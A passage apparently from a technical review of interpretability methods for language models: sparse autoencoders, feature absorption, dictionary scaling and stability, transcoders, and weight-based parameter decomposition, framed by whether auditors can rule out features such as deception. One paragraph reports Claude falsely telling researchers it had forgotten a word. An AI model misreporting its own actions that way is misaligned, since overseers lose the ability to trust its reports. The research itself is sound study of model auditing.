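The sparsity penalty itself can produce latents with good precision but gaps in their recall. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so whenever the child feature "is the word *short*" is active, the parent feature "starts with S" is active too.

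Let the parent have the direction $u$ and the child the direction $v$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A word such as "snake" produces the activation $u$, and "short" produces $u + v$. Consider a family of SAEs with one latent for each feature and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
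| Child latent | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |

At $\delta = 0$, these are the true features. For "snake", the parent latent is 1 and the child latent is 0, whatever $\delta$ is. For "short", the parent latent is $1 - \delta$ and the child latent is 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v.$$

This is exact for every $\delta$. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the expected sum of the latents is

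$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

which is smallest at $\delta = 1$. The parent latent is then silent on "short", and the child latent's direction includes "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the child latent must activate more strongly to compensate, but the sum for "short" still falls from 2 to 1.41. Absorption therefore lowers the loss in both cases.

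Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for that other feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. Neither superposition nor spare latents can be the cause, because this setup had neither.

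The effect also appeared when the child occurred with its parent only 95% of the time, but the parent latent then activated more weakly instead of turning off. TopK doesn't avoid the problem. A BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it has a limited number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them to represent something else. The same pattern appeared in a test with 12 features.

Checking only the directions can miss absorption. In the four-feature test, the parent's decoder direction was correct, but its latent fired on only 20% of inputs, while the parent occurred on 25%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a larger synthetic test that scores the directions and the firing separately. It has 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies.

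It is also debatable whether the SAE has made a mistake. The data contain only $u$ and $u + v$, never $v$ alone, so the directions $u$ and $u + v$ explain them just as well as $u$ and $v$. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes a rich variety of feature combinations, but a strict hierarchy rules some of them out. Deciding between the two descriptions would require evidence about how the model uses the directions, such as whether later layers detect the S in "short" and "snake" in the same way.

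Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a parent latent replaces its children. Suppose $k$ children are active and each differs from the shared direction by a distance $\alpha$. Using only the parent latent saves $k - 1$ active latents and adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the merger lowers the loss when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

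With three children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. So a strong penalty can merge related features, but weakening it does not remove the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, because their argument holds for any positive penalty.

### A thousand latents for two clusters

Makelov and colleagues constructed a case where, if an SAE has too many latents, training favours using the extra ones. Their data form two equally common clusters in 100 dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. Each point is its cluster's centre plus random noise with variance 1 in each dimension. A person would describe the data with two features, one for each cluster.

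An SAE with two latents learns this description for a suitable range of penalties. Makelov and colleagues then built an SAE with 1,000 latents without training it. They drew the latents' directions at random from the same two clusters and adjusted only the encoder's overall scale to suit the penalty. Its total loss, including the L1 penalty, was lower than that of the best two-latent solution at every penalty they tested. They stopped raising the penalty once the two ideal latents fired on less than 2% of the examples.

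This is because noise contributes 100 of the 104 in a data point's average squared length. Two latents along $\mu$ and $-\mu$ can rebuild only the part of each point that lies on that line, which accounts for 5 of the 104. The 1,000 latents of the large SAE all point in different directions, so they can also rebuild some of the noise off that line.

More data would not help, because Makelov and colleagues fixed how the large SAE would be built before drawing any data and estimated its loss on unlimited data. When they trained SAEs with many latents on these clusters, the trained SAEs also used many latents. A researcher who did not already know there were two clusters could not have discovered this by choosing the dictionary with the lowest loss.

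Makelov and colleagues caution that splitting may not be a failure. If a model's activations vary in many small ways within a category, a sparse description of them may need many latents. But the loss doesn't distinguish between variation the model uses and variation it doesn't use.

### Models whose features are unknown

A researcher who trains an SAE on a language model can measure how much variance the SAE explains and how many of its latents are active. In the crowded synthetic test, BatchTopK reached respectable values on both measures but found only 0.1% of the features. It found 85% in the less crowded test. Nobody knows which test a language model resembles more, which depends on how many features the model has and how many are active at once. The good synthetic results therefore show that SAEs can work, but not that a particular dictionary is correct.

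A more direct check, suggested by the chess example, is to choose properties that a linear probe can read from the activations and test whether the latents detect them too. This can reveal gaps without a full list of features. But it covers only properties that somebody has thought to label, and an auditor who wants a complete list is mostly worried about the unlabeled ones.

Precise latents located most of the chess pieces, which suggests that when a latent has proved reliable on labelled examples, its firing can be good evidence that a property is present. If the latent doesn't fire, that is weaker evidence that the property is absent. A latent for "deception" could fire on most deceptive text but miss one specific kind because a more specialised latent has absorbed it. A very rare kind might have no latent at all.

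## What happens when feature dictionaries are trained on language models

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic trained very large dictionaries on their own commercial models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, of which about 12 million were live. If a model has one complete list of features, larger dictionaries should add what smaller ones missed and keep the rest unchanged. Repeated training runs should also produce the same features, and the part of the activations that the dictionary cannot explain should shrink towards zero.

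Several later projects used their computing power to cover more layers or train more dictionaries instead of training a single larger one. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, covers the layers of several Gemma 2 models with more than 400 dictionaries. According to Shi and colleagues, it used over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic spread 10 million latents across all the layers of an 18-layer model.

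### What the Claude dictionaries contained

Many of the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were abstract. Templeton and colleagues describe one that fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other programming errors. When the researchers set this latent to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

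Another latent fired on functions that add numbers. With this latent forced on, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the result as a sum. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. The model described itself as the bridge when this latent was set to ten times its usual maximum.

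These interventions are good evidence that the directions affect the model's behaviour as their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence that each direction is a single feature, because pushing the activations along a mixture of related features could have a similar effect. The researchers also chose these examples for their clear meanings, and some interventions pushed activations far beyond the values ordinary text produces.

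The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training data. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance of getting one.

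The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues suggest that the data must grow in proportion to the number of features. A dictionary with a billion live latents would have 85 times as many as their largest one, so training it would take roughly 7,000 times the compute if the same share of latents were dead. They think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimate that getting every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training the model itself.

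A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York State could together identify New York City.

### Latents that split and recombine

Larger dictionaries add information that smaller ones miss, but they also represent the shared information differently. For example, the "San Francisco" latent in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest.

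Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes. They inserted latents from a dictionary with 1,536 into one with 768, trained on the smallest GPT-2. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now adds it twice.

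Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these was a latent for the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Most of the remaining latents could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary, but some resembled several of its latents, as if the larger dictionary had combined them.

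The sparsity penalty encourages latents that combine features, as in the earlier example of a latent for French texts about a dog. It can also lead a large dictionary to learn "blue square" even if the model stores only "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It rebuilt the direction for Einstein from latents for "scientist", "famous person", "German" and a few others, including one for words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the latents that made up a direction, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

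This shows that the directions share structure, but not that the model assembles "Einstein" from those parts. Toy networks with too few dimensions for their features give similar directions to features that occur together, so a model with a separate feature for Einstein might well place it near "scientist" and "German". The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that it was not tested on activations or interventions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique, complete and indivisible set of features exists, and they conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to find one.

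### Latents that change between training runs

The list of features a dictionary learns depends on its random starting weights as well as its size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

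In the main setup, about half the latents were stable and a tenth unstable. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

As Gerasimov and colleagues lengthened training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

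The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

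The unstable latents were not random, however. The main directions among those from one run also described those from other runs well. The runs therefore seem to find the same region of the activation space but use different directions within it. This region is fairly large, since the unstable latents effectively fill about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

A synthetic test shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. With so many directions in one plane, many different sets of latents can fit the data about equally well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes an exact version of this for linear autoencoders, which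 have no sparsity constraint. Every best solution uses the same subspace, and the training procedure determines the directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

Agreement between runs does not prove that a latent is correct. Absorption, in which a specialised latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, lowers the training loss, so it could produce the same gap in the general latent in every run. Comparing runs does help detect meaningless latents, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable across runs, although many still received convincing descriptions.

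### The part that dictionaries leave out

Each doubling of a dictionary's size tends to reduce reconstruction error by less than the previous doubling did. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, going from 768 to 1,536 latents cut the error by 18%, while going from 49,152 to 98,304 cut it by 6%.

Engels and colleagues, whose 2025 study Shi and colleagues describe, fitted a curve to the share of variance that dictionaries of different sizes left unexplained in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With $N$ latents, the share is approximately

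$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}.$$

This leaves 31% of the variance unexplained with 16,384 latents, 22% with a million and 19% with a billion. If the curve continues beyond the sizes tested, the unexplained share would never fall below 18.6%, so no dictionary of this kind would explain more than about 81% of the variance. This limit does not necessarily apply to other methods.

Nobody has established what causes the floor. Gao and colleagues needed a similar constant for their dictionaries and suggested that activations contain an unstructured part. They found that doubling the dictionary reduces the error by about 3% on random data, compared with 16% on GPT-2 activations, so even modest noise would look like a floor. Engels and colleagues propose that activations include a dense component, which a sparse code describes badly. Known training defects, such as latents that fire too weakly, also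 add to the error. Superposition does not by itself imply a floor, because the bounds on overlap apply to linear readouts and an autoencoder is nonlinear.

Engels and colleagues partly predicted the residual with a linear function of the original activation vector, reaching an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The residual therefore has structure, but it may not consist of features that a person could name.

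The part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can also affect behaviour. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries to trace how a small Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that removing this unexplained part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through parts that the latents did not explain.

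The share of variance left unexplained is a poor guide to how much is missing. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, also described by Shi and colleagues, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part, made up of directions chosen for their influence on the words the model would produce, held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. An unexplained fifth of the variance could therefore contain almost nothing important or a great deal.

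### Circles and curves

A standard dictionary describes each feature as one direction with one strength. Some of what a model represents may not fit this form. Engels and colleagues found that language models place days of the week, months and years on circles. In a 2026 report on a counting task, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model represents the number of characters as a position along a curve.

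A dictionary can use many latents to represent one curved shape, as in the earlier example of a compass bearing. Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they needed far more latents for a curved shape than the shape has dimensions. Dividing a shape among many latents would look like the splitting that Leask and colleagues observed.

But separate one-dimensional features can also form a circle if they are correlated, as the twelve months did in Prieto and colleagues' networks. Seven points on a circle could be either a single angle or seven separate features, only one of which is active at a time.

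Which description is better depends on what the model does with the points. The angle is better if the model finds the day two days after Monday by moving two sevenths of the way around the circle, while seven features are better if it treats each day separately. Engels and colleagues found that changing the position on the circle in two models affected the models' answers to such questions, which favours the angle for that task. The character count is also hard to describe as separate features, because neighbouring counts have nearly the same representation.

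This is consistent with superposition, since a circle lies in a plane and planes can overlap just as directions can. But it makes the number of features in the list ambiguous.

### Directions held near a random start

People often judge a dictionary by whether its latents have clear descriptions. To test this measure, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and prevented some of the dictionaries from learning properly. For each latent they tested, one language model wrote a description from the text that activated it most. Another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

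Fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90, and dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to a random start scored 0.87. Each of those constrained directions could move up to 37 degrees, which keeps its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or above. In separate versions, Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder's directions completely or froze the encoder. The table shows three other measures for BatchTopK dictionaries. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a property such as sentiment, and editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

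| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions held near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A direction can become much more similar to a feature by moving 37 degrees. For example, 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. The encoder was also free to learn when each latent should fire. We can therefore conclude from the 0.87 that a latent can have a clear description while its direction is far from that of any feature, but not that meaningless directions are as good as learned ones.

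Repeating the training from different random starts would probably expose such a dictionary. If two runs each learned a direction with a similarity of about 0.6 to the same feature, those directions would have a similarity of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ to each other, well below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require.

Shi and colleagues report that trained dictionaries also did markedly better than dictionaries with frozen directions on a test based on a known circuit. The test comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, in which the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers had already worked out which parts of the model do this and what information they pass on. Makelov and colleagues took the activation from one sentence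 and tried to turn it into the activation from another that differed in, say, one name, by removing and adding only a few latents. They then checked whether the model's answer changed as it would if they had replaced the whole activation.

Limiting the number of latents makes this test harder to pass by accident. Enough random directions can add up to almost any change, so a successful edit that was allowed to use many latents would be weak evidence for the dictionary. The trained dictionaries still did worse than one that Makelov and colleagues built from labelled examples.

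The two studies are compatible. Completely frozen directions did badly both on the circuit and on the editing test of Korznikov and colleagues. In the editing test, directions that were partly free to change did about as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate dictionaries, not as a rejection of the method.

### Whether there is a complete list to find

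Optimists hold that the list of features exists and the dictionaries are too small or too crude to find it. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might identify the true features, and a theorem by Peng and colleagues gives conditions under which there would be one natural list. This view fits the findings that larger dictionaries add latents for rarer concepts and that a large share of latents reappear in almost every run. Its supporters can attribute latents like "blue square" to the sparsity penalty and hope that better training will avoid them. The floor in the residual is harder to explain this way, unless the method causes that too.

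On this view, an auditor could one day claim that a feature is absent, but only with a way to know that the list of features is complete. Templeton and colleagues had no such way, and no estimate of the total number of features. For now, if a concept is rare, a missing latent is weak evidence that the feature is absent. By their frequency rule, a concept that occurs less than about once in 12 million tokens more likely than not lacks its own latent, even in the largest Claude dictionary.

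Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. A small dictionary may have one latent for base64 text where a larger one has three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, and neither is wrong. If the features found depend on the dictionary's size, a claim that a feature is absent holds only for a particular dictionary. An auditor who finds no latent for deception might be using a dictionary that splits it across ten narrower latents or includes it in a broader one. The auditor would also have to check combinations of latents, and the number of combinations is enormous.

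Other researchers think a partial list is useful enough. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely answered that it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. Raising that latent to twice its usual maximum made the model answer that it could not forget the word. The researchers remark that they might not have thought to look for such a feature, and a dictionary can suggest it without anyone naming it first.

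Feature dictionaries have had mixed results in practice. In tests that Shi and colleagues review, Wu and colleagues found that dictionaries were not competitive with simpler methods for steering models and detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes beat probes built on latents on average, even when data were scarce or labels were wrong. A Google DeepMind team made dictionary research a lower priority in 2025 after its own negative results. These comparisons mostly involve properties that were already named and labelled, so a dictionary's ability to suggest new ones is no advantage.

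With only a partial list of features, researchers cannot claim that a model has no dangerous ones, which is the claim enumerative safety needs. They can still make narrower claims, such as that a probe trained on labelled examples of deception found no sign of it in one layer, or that certain well-tested latents stayed inactive throughout a set of conversations. Because of absorption, even the second claim would not rule out deception.

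## Methods that explain the weights with the help of data or training

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a layer, but researchers also want to know how the weights turn one state into the next. Suppose a dictionary for an MLP's input has a latent for Polish surnames, and a dictionary for its output has a latent that activates when the first one does. The signal between them passes through many neurons, which may be on for one input and off for another, so an experiment on one sentence reveals little about the next. The output latent might also activate for English surnames, or stay off for Polish surnames in some sentences. Researchers have sought explanations that hold for every input by replacing layers with sparse substitutes, splitting trained weights into parts, and training models whose weights are easier to read.

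### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a transcoder. It has the same two steps as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_d\, z + b_d.$$

Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus an L1 penalty on $z$. Each latent $i$ reads the residual stream along an encoder direction $e_i$ and writes to it along a decoder direction $d_i$. If latent $j$ belongs to the transcoder of a later layer, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to the sum that activates latent $j$ on the same token is

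$$z_i(x)\,\langle d_i, e_j\rangle.$$

The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input, while the inner product is fixed once training ends. If the inner product is 0.2, latent $i$ adds 0.6 to the sum when its value is 3 and nothing when its value is 0, whatever else the text contains. SAEs on either side of the real MLP don't give a link of fixed strength, because the strength depends on which neurons are active. When a link runs through an attention head, the head's weights determine the fixed part, and the attention score is a second factor that varies with the input.

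The fixed part lets a researcher guess what a latent does without looking at examples. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the embedding of every token by the encoder direction of one latent in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings.

They trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one of these models, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable, so the extra information about the weights did not make the latents harder to understand. Circuits may not need a substitute layer at all, since Arora and colleagues found that the MLP's own neurons give equally sparse descriptions.

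The fixed part is a virtual weight, so it also contains interference.

### Error terms in cross-layer transcoders

When a model strengthens the same feature over several layers, ordinary transcoders represent it with a separate latent in each layer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. A single latent can therefore represent the feature across all those layers. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph that shows which latents are active and how strongly they are linked.

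They measure the quality of such a graph with a replacement score, the share of the influence from input to output that passes through latents. The score was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer ones. The rest of the influence, which for cross-layer transcoders is the unexplained 39% mentioned earlier, passes through error terms. An error term is the difference between an MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction of it. The researchers add these terms back so that the graph gives the same output as the model.

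An error term affects later latents, but the graph doesn't explain where it came from, so if the decisive step in an answer happened there, the graph would show its effects but not its cause. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) adds that the graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. It also points out that the fixed weights between latents are so noisy that researchers have to analyse one prompt at a time to get clean circuits, which gives up part of what made transcoders attractive.

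### A layer with known neurons

A substitute could also predict a layer's output accurately while computing it differently. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model that let them check for this, and trained it on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active keep their values on any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors in a 256-dimensional stream.

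An SAE and a transcoder were trained on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest decoder direction was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. So learning from the layer's input as well as its output helped considerably, though neither method recovered the neurons exactly.

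The test favours the transcoder in one respect, because the layer has the same form and number of units as the transcoder, which made a perfect copy possible. An ordinary MLP has no exact sparse copy of this kind, and nobody knows its true units.

### Structure that the model does not use

Transcoders and SAEs both learn from activation vectors, but some of the structure in those vectors comes from the data and may not be structure that the model uses. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie on a spiral, and the layer only rotates the plane, treating every point alike. An SAE would learn latents for different stretches of the spiral. A transcoder would do the same, and link each stretch to its rotated version.

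Other structure is a by-product of computation. Take a layer with one input $x$ and three neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$. The next layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2),$$

which equals $x^2$ for $x = 0, 1, 2$ and $3$ and approximates it in between. As $x$ grows from 0 to 3, the activation vector moves first along $(1,0,0)$, then along $(1,1,0)$ and then along $(1,1,1)$. A sparse dictionary could describe the data well with these three directions. But the next layer only measures the vector along $(1,2,2)$, a direction that does not stand out in the activations at all. It stands out only in the next layer's weights.

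Defenders of dictionaries reply that a researcher can change a feature and see whether the output changes, which would expose structure that the model does not use. They add that a latent for "red square" is informative even if the model stores "red" and "square" separately. They also argue that weights have no meaning without inputs. A network that separates A from B may be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and a researcher cannot learn that from the weights alone.

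The critics answer that a direction close to a real feature would also pass the test of changing the output. They add that the neurons already describe the activations perfectly, so dictionaries would be unnecessary if any description with the right information were good enough. They see the whole task as finding the description that the model's own computations follow. Their examples show that activations can be misleading, but not how often this happens in a language model.

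### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for this description in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It writes a network's parameters as a sum of components and makes three demands:

- The components add up to the original parameters.
- As few components as possible are necessary on any one input.
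- Each component is simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank.

Many factorisations of a matrix satisfy the first demand. The second one helps to choose between them, as a layer that copies its two inputs illustrates. Its weight matrix is the identity, which one can split in at least two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

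All four components have rank one. Suppose every input is a multiple of $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. Then the second split needs only one component per input, because the other gives zero, while the first split always needs both. If the inputs lay along the axes instead, the first split would be better. The weights are the same in both cases, so the method needs data to choose between the splits.

APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, runs the network with only the top few, and trains the components so that the output stays the same. This takes a lot of memory because each component is as large as the entire network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a method that also looks for sparsely used directions among the parameters but reconstructs gradients on individual inputs instead of the weights.

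Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach cheaper. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces of the form $u v^\top$. A piece measures the layer's input along $v$ and writes the result along $u$. A second network estimates the importance $g$ of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1, and training then multiplies the piece by

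$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can have any strength, and the output should not change.

The random strengths rule out decompositions that have a special component for each training input, which reproduces the model's output on that input but has nothing to do with how the model works. Such a decomposition matches the model perfectly when the researcher switches off all the other components, but those components spoil the output when they are partly on. Random strengths also expose pairs of components that cancel each other, because removing only one of them changes the output, while removing both does not.

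Random strengths may miss the worst combinations. VPD, the version described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), therefore adds an adversary that uses gradient ascent to find the values of $r$ that damage the output most. VPD also penalises pieces that are important on many inputs. Without this penalty, some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the measurement along $v$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

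### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding table. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these stayed live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 were active on each token.

The full list of pieces is at least as long as the original weights. Each piece of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers and each piece of an MLP matrix has 3,840, so the live pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total. The advantage is that only about 2% of the pieces matter on any one token.

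The number of live pieces, unlike the number of latents in a dictionary, hardly depended on how many the researchers allowed. When they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed live in every run. This is a slightly different count, which includes pieces active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders on the same model used almost all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. The ablation test probably explains the difference. If VPD split one piece into several specialised ones, the idle ones would often be partly on and would distort the output.

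This suggests that the count depends more on the model than on the researchers' settings. It does not by itself mean that every run found the same pieces.

The pieces are operations, though, and their number is not the number of features. VPD can find more pieces in a matrix than the matrix has dimensions, but in the four matrices of the model's second attention layer it found only 15, 48, 226 and 97 live pieces, all well below the width of 768. One piece can handle many features. For example, two pieces in that layer are important on more than 96% of tokens. Together they make several attention heads attend to recent tokens, whatever those tokens are. Removing their interaction eliminated this behaviour in every head that showed it clearly.

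Some of the pieces that VPD finds in one layer respond to newlines, to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", or to the word "it". VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders is in attention, because transcoders replace only MLPs. For the MLPs, VPD reached a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives.

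Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, on a task they chose because it seemed to involve few pieces. They found a piece that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked but also affected other predictions. A conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples gave a better result.

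### Ablations that still break the model

An adversary can damage the model by weakening pieces with an estimated importance of 0, which would be impossible if the estimates were right. The table shows how far the predictions move from the original ones, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
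| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 40 means that the altered model typically makes the tokens that the original predicted less likely by a factor of about $e^{40}$, so its predictions are useless. The adversary has to use the same strengths for a whole batch of text, so it can't tailor its attack to each sentence.

Some weakness of this kind may be unavoidable. Idle pieces produce a little interference, and an adversary can choose the ones whose interference adds up, much like the worst-case inputs in the proofs about linear readouts. Demanding complete robustness could therefore rule out good decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they think their decomposition could be substantially more robust.

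The decomposition is also inexact without an adversary. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With random strengths for the unneeded pieces, the loss is 2.84, which the model had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces with importance above zero gives a loss of 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12%. The supposedly unneeded pieces therefore together improve the model's predictions somewhat.

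The explanation researchers get can depend heavily on how they remove pieces. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction with all the others off, and found a set of 14. This set failed completely once an adversary could turn the others partly on. For the prediction of ">" two tokens earlier, directly after "u", a set that withstood the adversary during the search had 162 pieces.

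In the larger circuit for the prediction after "v", removing the output pieces of the second attention layer made no difference when all pieces outside the circuit were off. Removing the same pieces from the full model lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that this layer was irrelevant.

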